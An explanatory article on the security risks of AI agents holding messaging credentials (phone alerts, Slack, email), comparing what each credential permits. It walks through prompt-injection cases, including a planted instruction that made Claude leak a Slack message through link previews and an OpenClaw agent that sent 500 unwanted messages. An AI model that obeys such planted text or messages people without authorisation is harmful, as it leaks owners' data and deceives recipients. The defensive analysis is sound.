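# Security risks of giving AI agents access to push notification and messaging services

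## How an agent comes to act on a messaging service

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Many agents can send messages, such as phone alerts, team chat posts, texts and email. To send one, an agent needs a credential, a secret that the messaging service accepts as proof of authorisation. The agent's owner, the person or organisation it works for, usually creates the credential once and stores it where the agent's software can use it. The service then delivers almost any message sent with the credential, and it usually cannot check whether the owner would have approved it.

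An AI assistant might read its owner's mail and calendar, send alerts to her phone and post in her team's chat. Such assistants are now common. The official introduction to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to outside systems, gives calendar access as one of its first examples. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole field with an agent that searches recent email for mentions of an event and saves a summary. The owner can set up her assistant in an afternoon. She signs in at her mail provider and approves access to mail and calendar, then pastes in a key for a phone-alert service and a web address belonging to the team chat. The assistant now holds three different kinds of credential.

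### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the owner has told the assistant to alert her phone whenever something changes her plans for the day. At six in the morning an airline writes that her 9:40 flight will now leave at 7:15.

The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, fetches the email and passes its text to the model with the owner's instruction and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it takes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model receives this description and later the tool's result, but never the program behind the tool. The owner's request and the airline's text therefore reach the model as words in the same input. The model doesn't need the credential, and a careful design keeps the credential out of that input.

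The model then emits a tool call, a structured request that names the phone-alert tool and supplies the text "Flight moved to 07:15". Nothing has happened yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it; the application has to take the arguments out of the request and carry out the operation. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do this instead.)

At this point the runtime has the instruction, the email and the proposed alert, and no later party on the route will have all three. It can refuse the call, ask the owner, or let the call through. Because it is ordinary software, it cannot easily judge whether the alert is a reasonable interpretation of what she asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, still argues that authority should be decided here, separately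 for each action. The common alternative is to decide it at setup, when someone gives the agent a broad credential.

If the runtime allows the call, it passes the call to a connector, the program that links the runtime to one outside service. The connector adds the credential. For example, Pushover, a service that delivers alerts to phones, requires a token for the sending application, a key for the receiving user or group, and the message. The connector gets the token and key from its settings and the message from the tool call. It has no record of the owner's instruction, and it receives no part of the email except what the model copied into the message.

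The service checks the credential and delivers the alert. This check can be narrow. In OAuth, the internet standard for giving programs limited access to an account, the credential is a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) lists the grounds on which a service rejects a request: the request is malformed, the token has expired or is otherwise invalid, or the token carries too few permissions. The list does not include the reason for the request. Once the alert is delivered, the phone buzzes, the runtime passes a confirmation back to the model, and the model either stops or calls another tool.

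Had a prankster written the email, the service would have received the same token, the same key and the same twenty-one characters.

Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a separation of roles. The party that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. They recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The phone-alert service has only a small part of the first record (somebody once registered this application and got a token for it) and none of the second. The inbox is awkward because it belongs in both records. The assistant has permission to read it, and anyone who knows the owner's address can put text there.

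### The credentials and the standard that links them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. An agent can authenticate with a valid token and still, as Surapani and colleagues note, lack the authority for a particular action. In the example, the phone-alert service authenticates the assistant every time, but it can check only whether the token may send alerts to this user, not whether an alert matches what the owner wanted that morning.

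An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a string that the service issues to a program, which must then include it in every request. The assistant's Pushover token is an API key, though service documentation uses "key" and "token" loosely.

A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who has it. According to Jones and Hardt, the holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. A visitor who copied the assistant's mail token from a settings file could make the same requests as the assistant from their own laptop until the token expired or somebody cancelled it.

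OAuth lets people give an application access to their accounts without giving it their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the protocol's core document, describes the problems with the older practice of sharing passwords. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach everything in the account with no time limit. The owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Under OAuth, the owner signs in with her mail provider and approves the assistant's request there. The assistant's software receives a grant representing her approval and exchanges it for an access token, a string that stands for particular permissions over a particular period. Each named permission is a scope, such as "may read mail" or "may send messages". Providers define their own scopes, and no central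 registry lists them.

Access tokens often expire quickly. The software can use a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential, to get a new access token without asking the owner again. It sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, not to the mail server. An assistant that the owner approved once in March may therefore still be getting new mail tokens in October.

An incoming webhook is simpler than any of this. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes it as a unique web address where a program sends text to be posted in the workplace chat. The address is the credential, and Mattermost, which makes similar chat software, tells administrators to keep it secret because anyone who has it can post. Slack's *Incoming Webhooks* advises against writing it into source code, as with tokens. The address that the assistant's owner pasted in for her team chat is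 an incoming webhook.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connectors. Anthropic created it to give AI applications a uniform way to reach tools and data. A connector that follows the standard is called an MCP server, though Claude, Anthropic's assistant, lists it to users as a "connector", according to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The standard is widely used, and its use is growing. In announcing its July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

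MCP standardises how tool calls are made, but it specifies less about who may send what. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made authorisation optional and directed connectors running on the user's own machine to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. The rules are stricter for connectors on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a connector to forward the token it received from the runtime and requires a separate token for the outside service. This is sensible, since a token meant for one system should not give access to another. It also means that when the assistant posts through a remote chat connector, the chat service authenticates the connector, which adds a step between the service and the owner.

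Requests became self-contained in the July 2026 version, so each carries the protocol version, the client software's identity and capabilities, and the tool's name and arguments. None of those fields is meant to hold the owner's instruction or the email that prompted the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" but adds that there should always be a person able to deny a call. In such documents, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval. The runtime, which the Model Context Protocol architecture calls the host, is responsible for enforcing policy and consent.

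### What separates an agent from a notification script

Programs held keys like these long before anyone connected a language model to them. Pushover publishes a one-line sample command that sends a "hello world" alert once the user fills in the application's token and the recipient's key. Slack documents an automated workflow that stores a webhook address as a secret and posts to a channel someone chose at installation.

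A script like this can misbehave by sending an alert at three in the morning or sending it four hundred times. It can also include a stranger's words if the programmer lets it quote the subject line of an incoming email. But the programmer set the recipient, the trigger, and the wording around the quotation in code. Unless that code has a flaw, the subject line cannot redirect the alert to someone else or make the script open the calendar.

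The service checks the key in the same way when an assistant uses it, but the model now composes the request. The model decides whether to send a message, which tool to use and what to write, and it also chooses the recipient if the tool takes one as an argument. It bases these decisions on text that strangers may have written.

An agent that reads outside material is exposed to prompt injection, in which the model follows text in that material as if it were an instruction from its owner. For example, a stranger might send the owner an email that includes a request for the assistant to post the week's appointments in the team chat. If the model complies, the agent shares private calendar information with everyone in the channel, through a webhook the owner set up herself. Security writers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks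 that authority.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why an agent that ignored every instruction in what it reads would fail at much of what people want from it. A tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise one problem report may find that the report depends on another and reasonably decide to summarise both. In the running example, an owner who says "sort out the scheduling emails" wants the assistant to act when a colleague writes to move a call to four o'clock. On their account, this welcome flexibility differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor ways of telling where an instruction came from.

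The same paper also contrasts the permissions of phone apps and agents. A developer builds a phone app for a fixed set of purposes, so the developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to read, and its proper permissions depend on its task, which is given in ordinary language and may change an hour later. For example, the owner may want one alert on her phone at eight and meeting notes in the team chat at nine, but the agent's stored credentials permit both at either time.

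The owner also cannot rely on the model to check its own messages. The same input can yield different outputs, and training a model never to do something makes the behaviour unlikely without ruling it out. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a check that correctly refuses 99% of the time, leaving 1% that an attacker can exploit. Even without an attacker, a model that varies in this way will sometimes misread a legitimate email and, for example, alert its owner to a flight that belongs to someone else in the thread.

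### Four different failures

When an unwanted message goes out, people tend to say that the agent "was hacked". That phrase covers at least four events:

- Misdirection: someone gets text in front of the model, and the model follows it against the owner's wishes.
- Unprompted error: the model picks a wrong recipient, wording or moment although nobody tried to influence it.
- Credential theft: someone copies the credential and sends requests directly, without the agent.
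- Connector tampering: someone alters the program between runtime and service, so that it does something other than what the tool call specified.

All four can look the same to the messaging service because each can arrive as a well-formed request with a valid credential. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, for example, requests made with stolen tokens appear legitimate to the service that receives them.

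The remedies differ, however. Replacing the key shuts out a thief who copied the old one, but it doesn't stop misdirection, because the assistant will follow the next planted instruction with the new key. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends showing the owner what a tool call contains before it is sent, to prevent "malicious or accidental" leaks of data. This gives her a chance to catch misdirection and honest error, but not a thief's requests, which never pass through her runtime. It also offers little protection against a connector that displays one message and sends another.

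Misdirection can also lead to theft, because a planted instruction may get the model to reveal the credential if its input contains it. An attacker who controls a connector usually has the credential already, and can also misdirect the model through the tool descriptions that the connector supplies. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification requires the runtime to distrust a connector's labels for its own tools, such as "read-only", unless the connector comes from a trusted source.

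## What each kind of messaging credential permits

A messaging service will do only what the credential permits, whether an unwanted message results from a planted instruction, a mistake by the model or theft of the credential. Credentials vary widely in what they permit. The webhook address for the owner's team chat can post to one channel, while a string of similar length in a company's settings file may allow whoever holds it to send email in the name of every employee.

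Messaging credentials differ in whom the holder can message, whose name appears on the message, whether the holder can also read messages, whether the service itself can restrict recipients, whether the credential expires, and whether there is a limit on how much the holder can send. Restricting recipients at the service matters because a list of allowed recipients in the connector's settings restricts the model but not a thief who has copied the credential.

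Like Pushover, ntfy sends alerts to phones. It is open source, and people can run it on their own server or use a public one. A program sends each alert to a named topic, and every device subscribed to that topic receives it. Nobody has to sign up, according to ntfy's *Publishing* guide. Phone app developers use Google's Firebase Cloud Messaging (FCM) and the Apple Push Notification service (APNs) to notify people who have installed their apps. Telegram is a chat service with special accounts for automated senders, Twilio sends text messages for programs, and Microsoft Graph is the API for Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook mail.

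The table assumes an ordinary sending permission without optional extras.

| Credential | Whom can it message? | Name on the message | Can it read? | Can the service restrict recipients? | Does it expire? | Sending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover application token with a user or group key | Anyone whose key the sender has | The application's, or a title the sender writes | Only device names and receipts | No list, but each recipient needs a key | No | 10,000 free messages a month per account |
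| ntfy topic name on the public server | Every subscriber to the topic | The topic's, or a title the sender writes | Yes, the topic's messages | Only if the owner reserves the topic | No | 250 messages a day |
| FCM service-account key | Devices whose tokens the sender has, and all subscribers to a topic | The app's | No messages, but possibly other project data | No | Not by default | Per project and per device |
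| APNs signing key | Devices whose tokens the sender has | The app's | No | By app, if the key covers only one | No | Apple slows repeated sends to one device |
| Slack incoming webhook | One channel | The app's | No | Yes, fixed at setup | No | About one message a second |
| Slack bot token | Channels the bot has joined, and members directly | The app's | Only with reading scopes | By channel membership | Only with token rotation | Per channel and overall |
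| Slack user token | Anyone the user can message | The user's | Only with reading scopes | Only as for the user | Only with token rotation | Per channel and overall |
| Telegram bot token | People who have started a chat with the bot, and groups that have added it | The bot's | Yes, messages to the bot | No list, but people must start the chat | No | Per chat and overall |
| Twilio API key | Any phone number in permitted countries | A number or sender name on the account | Yes, past texts | By country | No | Depends on the sending number |
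| Gmail send permission | Any email address | The user's | No | Only through an organisation's mail rules | About an hour, renewable | Daily, by account type |
| Microsoft Graph, send as the signed-in user | Any email address | The user's | No | Only through an organisation's mail rules | About an hour, renewable | Per mailbox |
| Microsoft Graph, send as any mailbox | Any email address | Any mailbox in the organisation | No | Only through an organisation's mail rules | About an hour, renewable with the app's own secret | Per mailbox |

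Calling a credential a "sending key" can be misleading, because it may also read messages. A Telegram bot has a single token, which can both send messages and retrieve what people write to the bot. An ordinary Twilio key can list the texts an account has sent and received, but the account holder can instead create a restricted key without that permission.

The sending limits mostly protect the services from overload and spam. They can contain a flood of messages, but they don't stop an agent from sending a single false one. According to Pushover's *Message size and frequency limitations*, an alert to a group counts once for each member, and all of an account's applications share the monthly allowance. A runaway assistant could use up the messages that the owner's smoke-alarm script needs. The public ntfy server's daily limit still allows an alert every six minutes, all day. For Slack webhooks,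 Gareth Wilson, writing for the webhook company Hookdeck, gives a limit of about one message per second per channel, or 3,600 an hour.

### One channel against a workspace

When the assistant's owner created her webhook, Slack asked her to choose a channel. Anyone who has the webhook's address can post to that channel, but they can't change the channel, the sender's name or the icon. Slack returns "ok" but no message identifier, so the sender needs information from elsewhere in Slack to reply under its own earlier message. The sender also can't see colleagues' replies. If the workspace restricts who may post in its general channel, a webhook created by someone without that permission can't post there either.

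A Slack webhook normally posts to one channel, but a connector that holds one can sometimes reach others. Slack's older "legacy" webhooks let each request name a different channel, sender and icon, according to Slack's reference page for them. When an app obtains a webhook through OAuth, Slack's sample response includes both the webhook address and an access token with further scopes, including one for posting as a bot. A connector that stores both is not confined to one channel, even if it normally uses only the webhook.

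A bot token is tied to an app's installation in a whole workspace. The bot can post only in channels where it is a member and cannot post in a private conversation between two other people, according to *Permission Scopes*, a guide from Slack's parent company, Salesforce. But one optional scope lets a bot post in any public channel without joining, and another lets it choose a new name and icon for each message. In a workspace with 200 public channels, a webhook can post in one, while a bot with the first of these scopes can post in all 200 and message members individually.

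A webhook tool needs only the message text from the model. With a bot token, the model usually supplies the channel too, so an email that misleads the assistant can influence where a message goes as well as what it says. A developer can hard-code the channel in the connector, but Slack will not enforce that choice if the token is valid for other channels.

Unlike a webhook, a bot token lets the app edit and delete its own messages. This helps if the assistant posts the owner's medical appointment in the team channel, because the bot can delete the message. With a webhook, the owner has to find someone with the right to delete it. The same permission could also be used to delete an incriminating message before anyone notices it.

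### Posting as the assistant or as its owner

Slack has two main types of token. A bot token posts under the app's name, and a user token posts under a person's name (Ussery, 2026, *Bot and user tokens explained*). Both types can have chat:write, the scope for posting, so someone who checks only the list of scopes may not know whether the assistant will post as "Calendar Assistant" or as its owner.

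If a message that Thursday's meeting has moved appears under the name "Calendar Assistant", her colleagues know that software wrote it and may check with her. If the same message appears under her name, they have reason to believe she wrote it. Ussery, an engineer at Slack, says that a user token indicates that "a user's actions triggered the event". That is a fair assumption for an app with a "post this for me" button, but not for an agent that decides to post after reading a stranger's email, because the owner may have taken no action since she installed it.

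User and bot tokens also differ in the permissions they inherit. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a user token represents the access its user has to channels, conversations and other people. The app still needs the relevant scope to read messages, and the user's own access determines which messages that scope covers. If a user approves an assistant in March and joins a confidential hiring channel in November, the assistant may then be able to read that channel too. A bot starts without the user's memberships, and someone has to add it to each private channel.

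When an employee leaves and the company deactivates her account, an app that relies on her user token stops working, but an app that uses a bot token does not. Ussery counts this as an advantage, and it is one for a service that should keep running. But it also means that an assistant can keep posting after the only person who knew its purpose has left, unless someone remembers to remove it.

A bot with its own identity can still sometimes borrow a person's access. For automated workflows, Slack issues bot tokens that expire when a step finishes or after 15 minutes. Under what Slack calls "borrowed visibility", such a token lets the bot see a private channel it has not joined, but only for that run and only if the person who started the workflow is a member and either started it there or selected the channel in the workflow's form. The bot still cannot act as that person.

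With email, too, the owner can give the assistant its own mailbox or let it send from hers. Recipients can tell more about who is writing from a separate address, and access to the new mailbox doesn't include her years of private mail. But if the new address uses her company's domain, outsiders may still take the assistant's messages as official.

### One phone against every user of an app

If the connector's settings contain only the owner's Pushover user key and the model cannot supply another, a bad alert will reach only the owner's devices.

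An assistant with a Pushover key may reach more people than its user expects. Pushover group keys look identical to user keys, and Pushover returns the same response to a message sent to either. If a user pastes in the key for her family's group, the assistant will send its alerts to the whole family, and nothing in its tool result will show this. A program with several individual keys can also message up to 50 users in one request.

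Suppose a chain of gyms uses an agent to tell members when a class changes. The members have installed the chain's booking app, and the agent works through the server that sends the app's notifications. If the server uses FCM, it authenticates with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The server can send to one phone by using its registration token, a string that identifies a single installation of the app, or to every installation subscribed to a topic. If every installation subscribes to a topic for general news, one request reaches all the members, and each sees a notification with the gym's name and icon.

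Sending a notification through APNs requires a signing key and a separate device token for each phone. A thief who obtained only the key could not send to anyone. An agent that works through the gym's server could, because the server normally has both the key and the device tokens. Some APNs keys cover every app that a developer publishes, so the chain should check whether its key also works for its staff app.

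The service account that Google sets up by default for Firebase's server software can access much more of the project than notifications, including its databases and user accounts. A gym that gives an agent this credential to announce a cancelled yoga class may also have given it access to the membership records. The gym can create a narrower account for notifications alone, but Google does not set one up by default.

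A mistaken alert at six in the morning wakes the assistant's owner in one case and a gym's entire membership in the other, even though the model's error might be the same and each alert might take only one request.

### One mailbox against every mailbox

Email can reach anyone with an address, and the recipient doesn't have to install an app or start a conversation first. The important difference between mail permissions is whom the program can send as.

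Google has a narrow scope, gmail.send, that allows a program to send mail as the user without reading her mail. Two broader scopes also permit sending. A program with gmail.compose can send drafts as well as create them, though the scope's name suggests only drafting. A connector might request gmail.modify to label and archive messages, but that scope also allows it to send new ones. The assistant in the running example needs only to read mail. If its developer requested gmail.modify for convenience, the owner has also authorised it to write to anyone as her.

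Microsoft Graph uses one name, Mail.Send, for two different permissions. The delegated version lets a program send from the mailbox of a signed-in user who has approved it. The application version requires an administrator's approval and works without anyone signing in. By default, it lets the program send from any mailbox in the organisation, and the program specifies which one in each request.

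An agent with the application permission can choose which of a company's mailboxes to send from, so it could send one message as the receptionist and the next as the finance director. Because the messages would come from the company's own mail system, a recipient's technical checks for forged senders would not catch them. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, normally saves a copy in the sender's "Sent Items" folder, but the agent can turn this off in its request. The finance director might then find no trace of the message in her mailbox.

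Microsoft's application permission serves programs that must run without anyone signed in, such as a payroll program that sends 300 payslips overnight. An administrator can confine such a program to selected mailboxes. But a developer may also choose the application permission for an assistant that serves one person, to avoid the work of signing that person in and renewing their approval. Google's close equivalent is domain-wide delegation, which lets an administrator authorise a service account to act as any user in the organisation within a list of scopes. If that list includes gmail.send, the account can send email as any of those users.

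Exchange Online gives each mailbox its own sending allowance, so a program that can use 300 mailboxes can send far more messages than a program with one, although Microsoft also caps an organisation's total external mail. Neither version of the Mail.Send permission lets a program read anything.

### Why "send only" is wider than it sounds

On most of these services, permission to send messages allows more than displaying text, including sending links. Pushover turns web addresses in a message into tappable links and lets the sender attach one more, with a title shown in place of the address. This attached link can open another app on the phone, such as one that places calls or writes texts.

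An ntfy alert can carry buttons that make the recipient's phone send a web request when tapped. The sender writes each button's label and separately specifies the request's address and content. The documentation gives the example of an alert about an open garage door, with a button that closes it by sending a request to an address on a home network. This is useful because the owner's phone can reach devices that an outside sender cannot. But the label doesn't have to match the request, so a button marked "Dismiss" could open the garage.

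Another kind of ntfy button sends a signal to other apps on an Android phone. If the owner has set up an automation app to respond, the signal can start almost anything that app can do. The documentation mentions taking pictures, changing settings and reading files. A simpler button copies text chosen by the sender to the clipboard. An alert cannot take over an ordinary phone by itself, because all of these buttons need a tap and the automation works only if the owner has set it up.

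A notification can reveal information about the recipient even if she doesn't tap it. An ntfy sender can specify an icon by its web address, and the phone downloads it automatically unless it has a recent copy. Whoever runs the server at that address can learn roughly when the alert arrived and the phone's IP address. Pushover prevents this for image attachments by requiring the sender to upload the file rather than link to it, and cites user privacy as one reason. However, the sender of a Pushover emergency alert can check whether the recipient has acknowledged it, or have Pushover notify a web address when she does.

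A credential for one channel may also give access to others. ntfy can send an alert as an email or, on a paid plan, as an automated phone call that reads the message aloud. Calls go only to numbers the account holder has verified. According to ntfy's guide for administrators, a server with email forwarding set up lets any user, even an anonymous one, send email to any address by default. The public ntfy server stopped allowing anonymous email because of abuse and now requires a verified address.

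The sender has considerable control over when a message appears and how long it stays. On Pushover, a high-priority alert sounds even during the owner's quiet hours, and an emergency alert can repeat every 30 seconds, up to 50 times, until she acknowledges it. The sender can also set the time shown on a message and make ordinary alerts delete themselves after a chosen number of seconds. ntfy lets a sender replace or remove an alert already on the phone. Its server records the change as a new entry and keeps the old one for a while, but the owner may no longer be able to see the original alert on her phone.

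On ntfy's public server, anyone who knows a topic's name can both publish to the topic and read its messages. ntfy calls the name "essentially a password", and its *Subscribe from the web app* explains that a person subscribes by typing it in. By default, the server stores messages for 12 hours so that phones with a poor connection can catch up. A stranger who discovers the name at noon may therefore be able to read an alert about the owner's flight that was sent at six that morning.

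People don't always treat topic names as passwords. An owner might call her topic "flights" or use her surname, and a stranger could guess either. The name is also part of the topic's web address and of an email address for publishing to it, so it can appear in browser histories and mail logs. A long random name is impractical to guess, and ntfy can generate one. Where the server allows it, the owner can also reserve the topic and decide who may use it.

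People who run their own ntfy server can give an account write-only access to a topic, so that it can send alerts there but not read them. To limit an assistant this way, they need to create its access token from that account. According to ntfy, a token can do everything its account can except change the password or delete the account, and tokens with narrower permissions are planned but not yet available. If the owner creates the assistant's token from an administrator account, the assistant can read and write every topic on the server.

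## The harm a message can do

An unwanted message can cause disclosure, deception or flooding. Disclosure means that private data reaches someone who should not have it. If the assistant posts "Oncology follow-up moved to Friday 10:00" in the team chat, the owner's colleagues learn something true that she had not told them. Deception means that a recipient acts on a false message from a sender they trust. If the assistant posts that Thursday's budget meeting is off when it isn't, six people may miss it. Flooding means that there are so many messages that they cost money, annoy people or bury other messages that matter. Even a correct reminder of the meeting becomes a flood if the assistant posts it 300 times.

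Deception in this sense can be unintentional. A model that misreads a date can send six people to the wrong room, just as an attacker can.

A message can do several kinds of harm, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another. A limit of ten messages an hour would stop an assistant from sending 300 reminders, but a single post could still reveal someone's hospital appointment. A colleague checking the assistant's posts for accuracy would approve that post because it was accurate.

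### How data leaves in a message

The simplest way for an assistant to leak data is in the text of a message. An assistant that has read its owner's calendar can copy any of it into a message, either by following a planted instruction or by including details that seemed relevant. Attachments can also contain more than anyone meant to send. If a client asks for one figure and the assistant attaches the spreadsheet, the client gets the other sheets too. A forwarded email can include months of earlier correspondence. In these cases the data goes to the message's recipients, so the owner can usually find out who has it.

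A link in a message can send data to someone who isn't a recipient. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site's server receives that text when someone opens the link. An attacker can plant an instruction that gets the model to write a link to the attacker's server, with the owner's data in the address. If a recipient clicks the link, the data appears in the server's log.

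Many chat applications make the click unnecessary. When someone posts a link, the application fetches the page to show a preview with its title and a picture. The fetch sends the same kind of request as a click, so the data can reach the attacker's server as soon as the agent posts. Willison (2024) names Slack and Discord as applications that do this, passing on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Willison also passes on the remedy for Slack, which lets a program turn off previews when it posts.

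Nine months later, a researcher reported the same leak in Anthropic's MCP server for Slack, a widely used connector published as an example for developers. In a demonstration from Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, a user asks Claude to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. An instruction planted in the document makes Claude take the latest message from one channel, put it in a link and post the link in another, private channel. When Slack fetches the link to preview it, the request sends the message to the researcher's server.

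The owner can restrict this connector to a single private channel, but that doesn't make it safe to let the agent post unsupervised. The restriction controls who can read the post, not which servers Slack contacts to build a preview. Blocking unknown sites on the owner's computer wouldn't help either, because the request comes from Slack's preview software.

Embrace The Red reported the leak on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, so it will not get a patch, although people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Anyone running a copy has to fix it themselves by adding two settings that turn off link and media previews. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. The researcher who reported the leak rated it 7.5. The severity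 for a particular owner depends on whether her agent has private data and also reads text from strangers.

The leak also affects agents that only answer their own users. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant often used through a chat application. According to *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, a planted instruction can get OpenClaw to include a link in its reply, and under OpenClaw's default settings on Telegram, the link's preview sends the data out. PromptArmor also ran a public site where people could test other combinations of agent and chat application and report the results. Volunteers chose what to test, so the results can't show how common the leak is.

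PromptArmor's remedy for OpenClaw is for each user to turn off Telegram previews in the settings. Without previews, an attacker has to wait for someone to click the link. PromptArmor mentions no change to the default by Telegram or OpenClaw's developers, and it asks chat companies to offer preview controls for individual chats and channels.

### Why people believe the sender

Recipients give a message from a colleague's account whatever trust they already have in that colleague, while a stranger has to win their trust through the wording of an email. A message from a staff account also lacks some of the usual warning signs, such as the label that many organisations add to email from outside.

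A notification from a company's own app probably has a similar advantage. A member of the gym has no sender's address to check, and every earlier notification from the gym was genuine. If the gym's agent sent a false notice that her payment had failed, with a link to pay again, she would have little reason to doubt it.

Most of the measured evidence comes from phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large university (*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, 2024). When the email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, 21.5% clicked the link and 10.9% entered data, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% when it appeared to come from a colleague they didn't know.

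The emails also differed in content. The supervisor's was about professional development, while the unknown colleague's offered a remote job, which is a familiar scam. Still, when Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, the 34 who completed it gave an average rating of 4.77 out of 5 to a statement that the internal address had influenced their trust. The language model GPT-4 had written about half the emails, and a communications professional had written the rest. For the supervisor's email, who wrote it made no significant difference.

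Attackers exploited this trust before language models could write convincing emails. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) covers 1,902 phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked employee accounts. Most of the attackers used generic wording, according to Bethany and colleagues' summary of the study, but the paper estimates that at least 11% of all the attackers still took over another account.

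Language models make it cheap to tailor each email to its recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 staff of a German university during its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address. Models running on the researchers' own hardware then used the results to write a short profile and an email to suit it, for about three cents. Of the 3,310 people who were sent these emails, 330 (10.0%) clicked. Generic emails had click rates of 3.7% when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails got a click rate of 24.2%.

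The gap between 10% and 4% probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to people the search had found nothing about. Among people with public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group, so part of the gap reflects who received which email. On the other hand, the university had warned its staff that a test was coming, and every email came from an outside address.

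An agent with access to its owner's mailbox has better material than this software had, because it can read what she and her colleagues are discussing that week and write to them from her real address. Neither of the university experiments combined private correspondence with a genuine account, so there is no click rate from them for this case. Such messages would probably get at least as many clicks as messages based on a web search and sent from an unfamiliar address.

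*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives some support for this. Participants in its user study rated 35 emails written by language models. They were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal (rank correlation −0.49, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation) or whose sender seemed more credible (−0.44). These are correlations between ratings, so they don't show that a more credible sender caused the lower suspicion.

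Click rates from one setting are a poor guide to those in another. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) used a similar method on 101 recruited participants, and its authors' summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, reports a click rate above 50%. That is five times the rate among the German university's staff, even though the 2024 study used older models.

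An agent that can also read replies can keep up a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their topics and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An assistant in a team chat could use that advantage if a colleague questioned a false message. The advantage would be much smaller in a phone alert, which has room for only a sentence or two. The experiments measured persuasion in open argument rather than impersonation of a colleague.

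An attacker can also exploit people's trust in the owner. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, about OpenClaw control panels that users had left open to the internet. Someone who got into one could impersonate the owner to her contacts and insert messages into ongoing conversations.

### Five hundred messages

No attacker has been reported in the best-known case of an agent flooding people with messages. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to send himself a news digest every morning at 5:30. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd says the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also sent unwanted messages to other contacts.

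The account is Boyd's own. The full Bloomberg story, published in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, mentions no attacker and gives no technical cause. The case looks like an unprompted error by the agent or a fault in the software around it, but the story doesn't give enough detail to tell which. Boyd called the software "half-baked" and changed the code in his copy to reduce the risk. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He said the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines.

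The sending limits on the services described earlier would have done little to stop such a flood. A Slack webhook can deliver 500 messages in less than nine minutes, and Pushover's free monthly allowance is enough to send that many twenty times. The public ntfy server would have stopped after 250 messages, which is still a lot for one person to receive.

On a service that charges for each text, the owner also pays for every message in a flood. Recipients who get 500 new messages from one sender may miss a bank's fraud warning among them, or may mute the sender and then miss a message they need. An attacker could start a flood to hide a real warning, using messages that are each true and harmless.

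### A tool that can alert only its owner

Suppose the owner limits the assistant to a single tool that sends alerts to her phone. The connector supplies her Pushover key, and the model supplies only the text. The assistant then can't post her appointments in the team chat, tell colleagues that a meeting is canceled, or flood her contacts as Boyd's agent did. A thief who copied the application token and her user key could alert only her, unless the thief also had other people's keys.

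A message can still mislead the agent's owner. If the agent misreads a date or acts on a prankster's email, its message can get her out of bed at five for a flight that leaves at 9:40 as planned. She has good reason to trust the sender because she set it up. This is deception under the definition above, even though the only victim is the person the agent works for.

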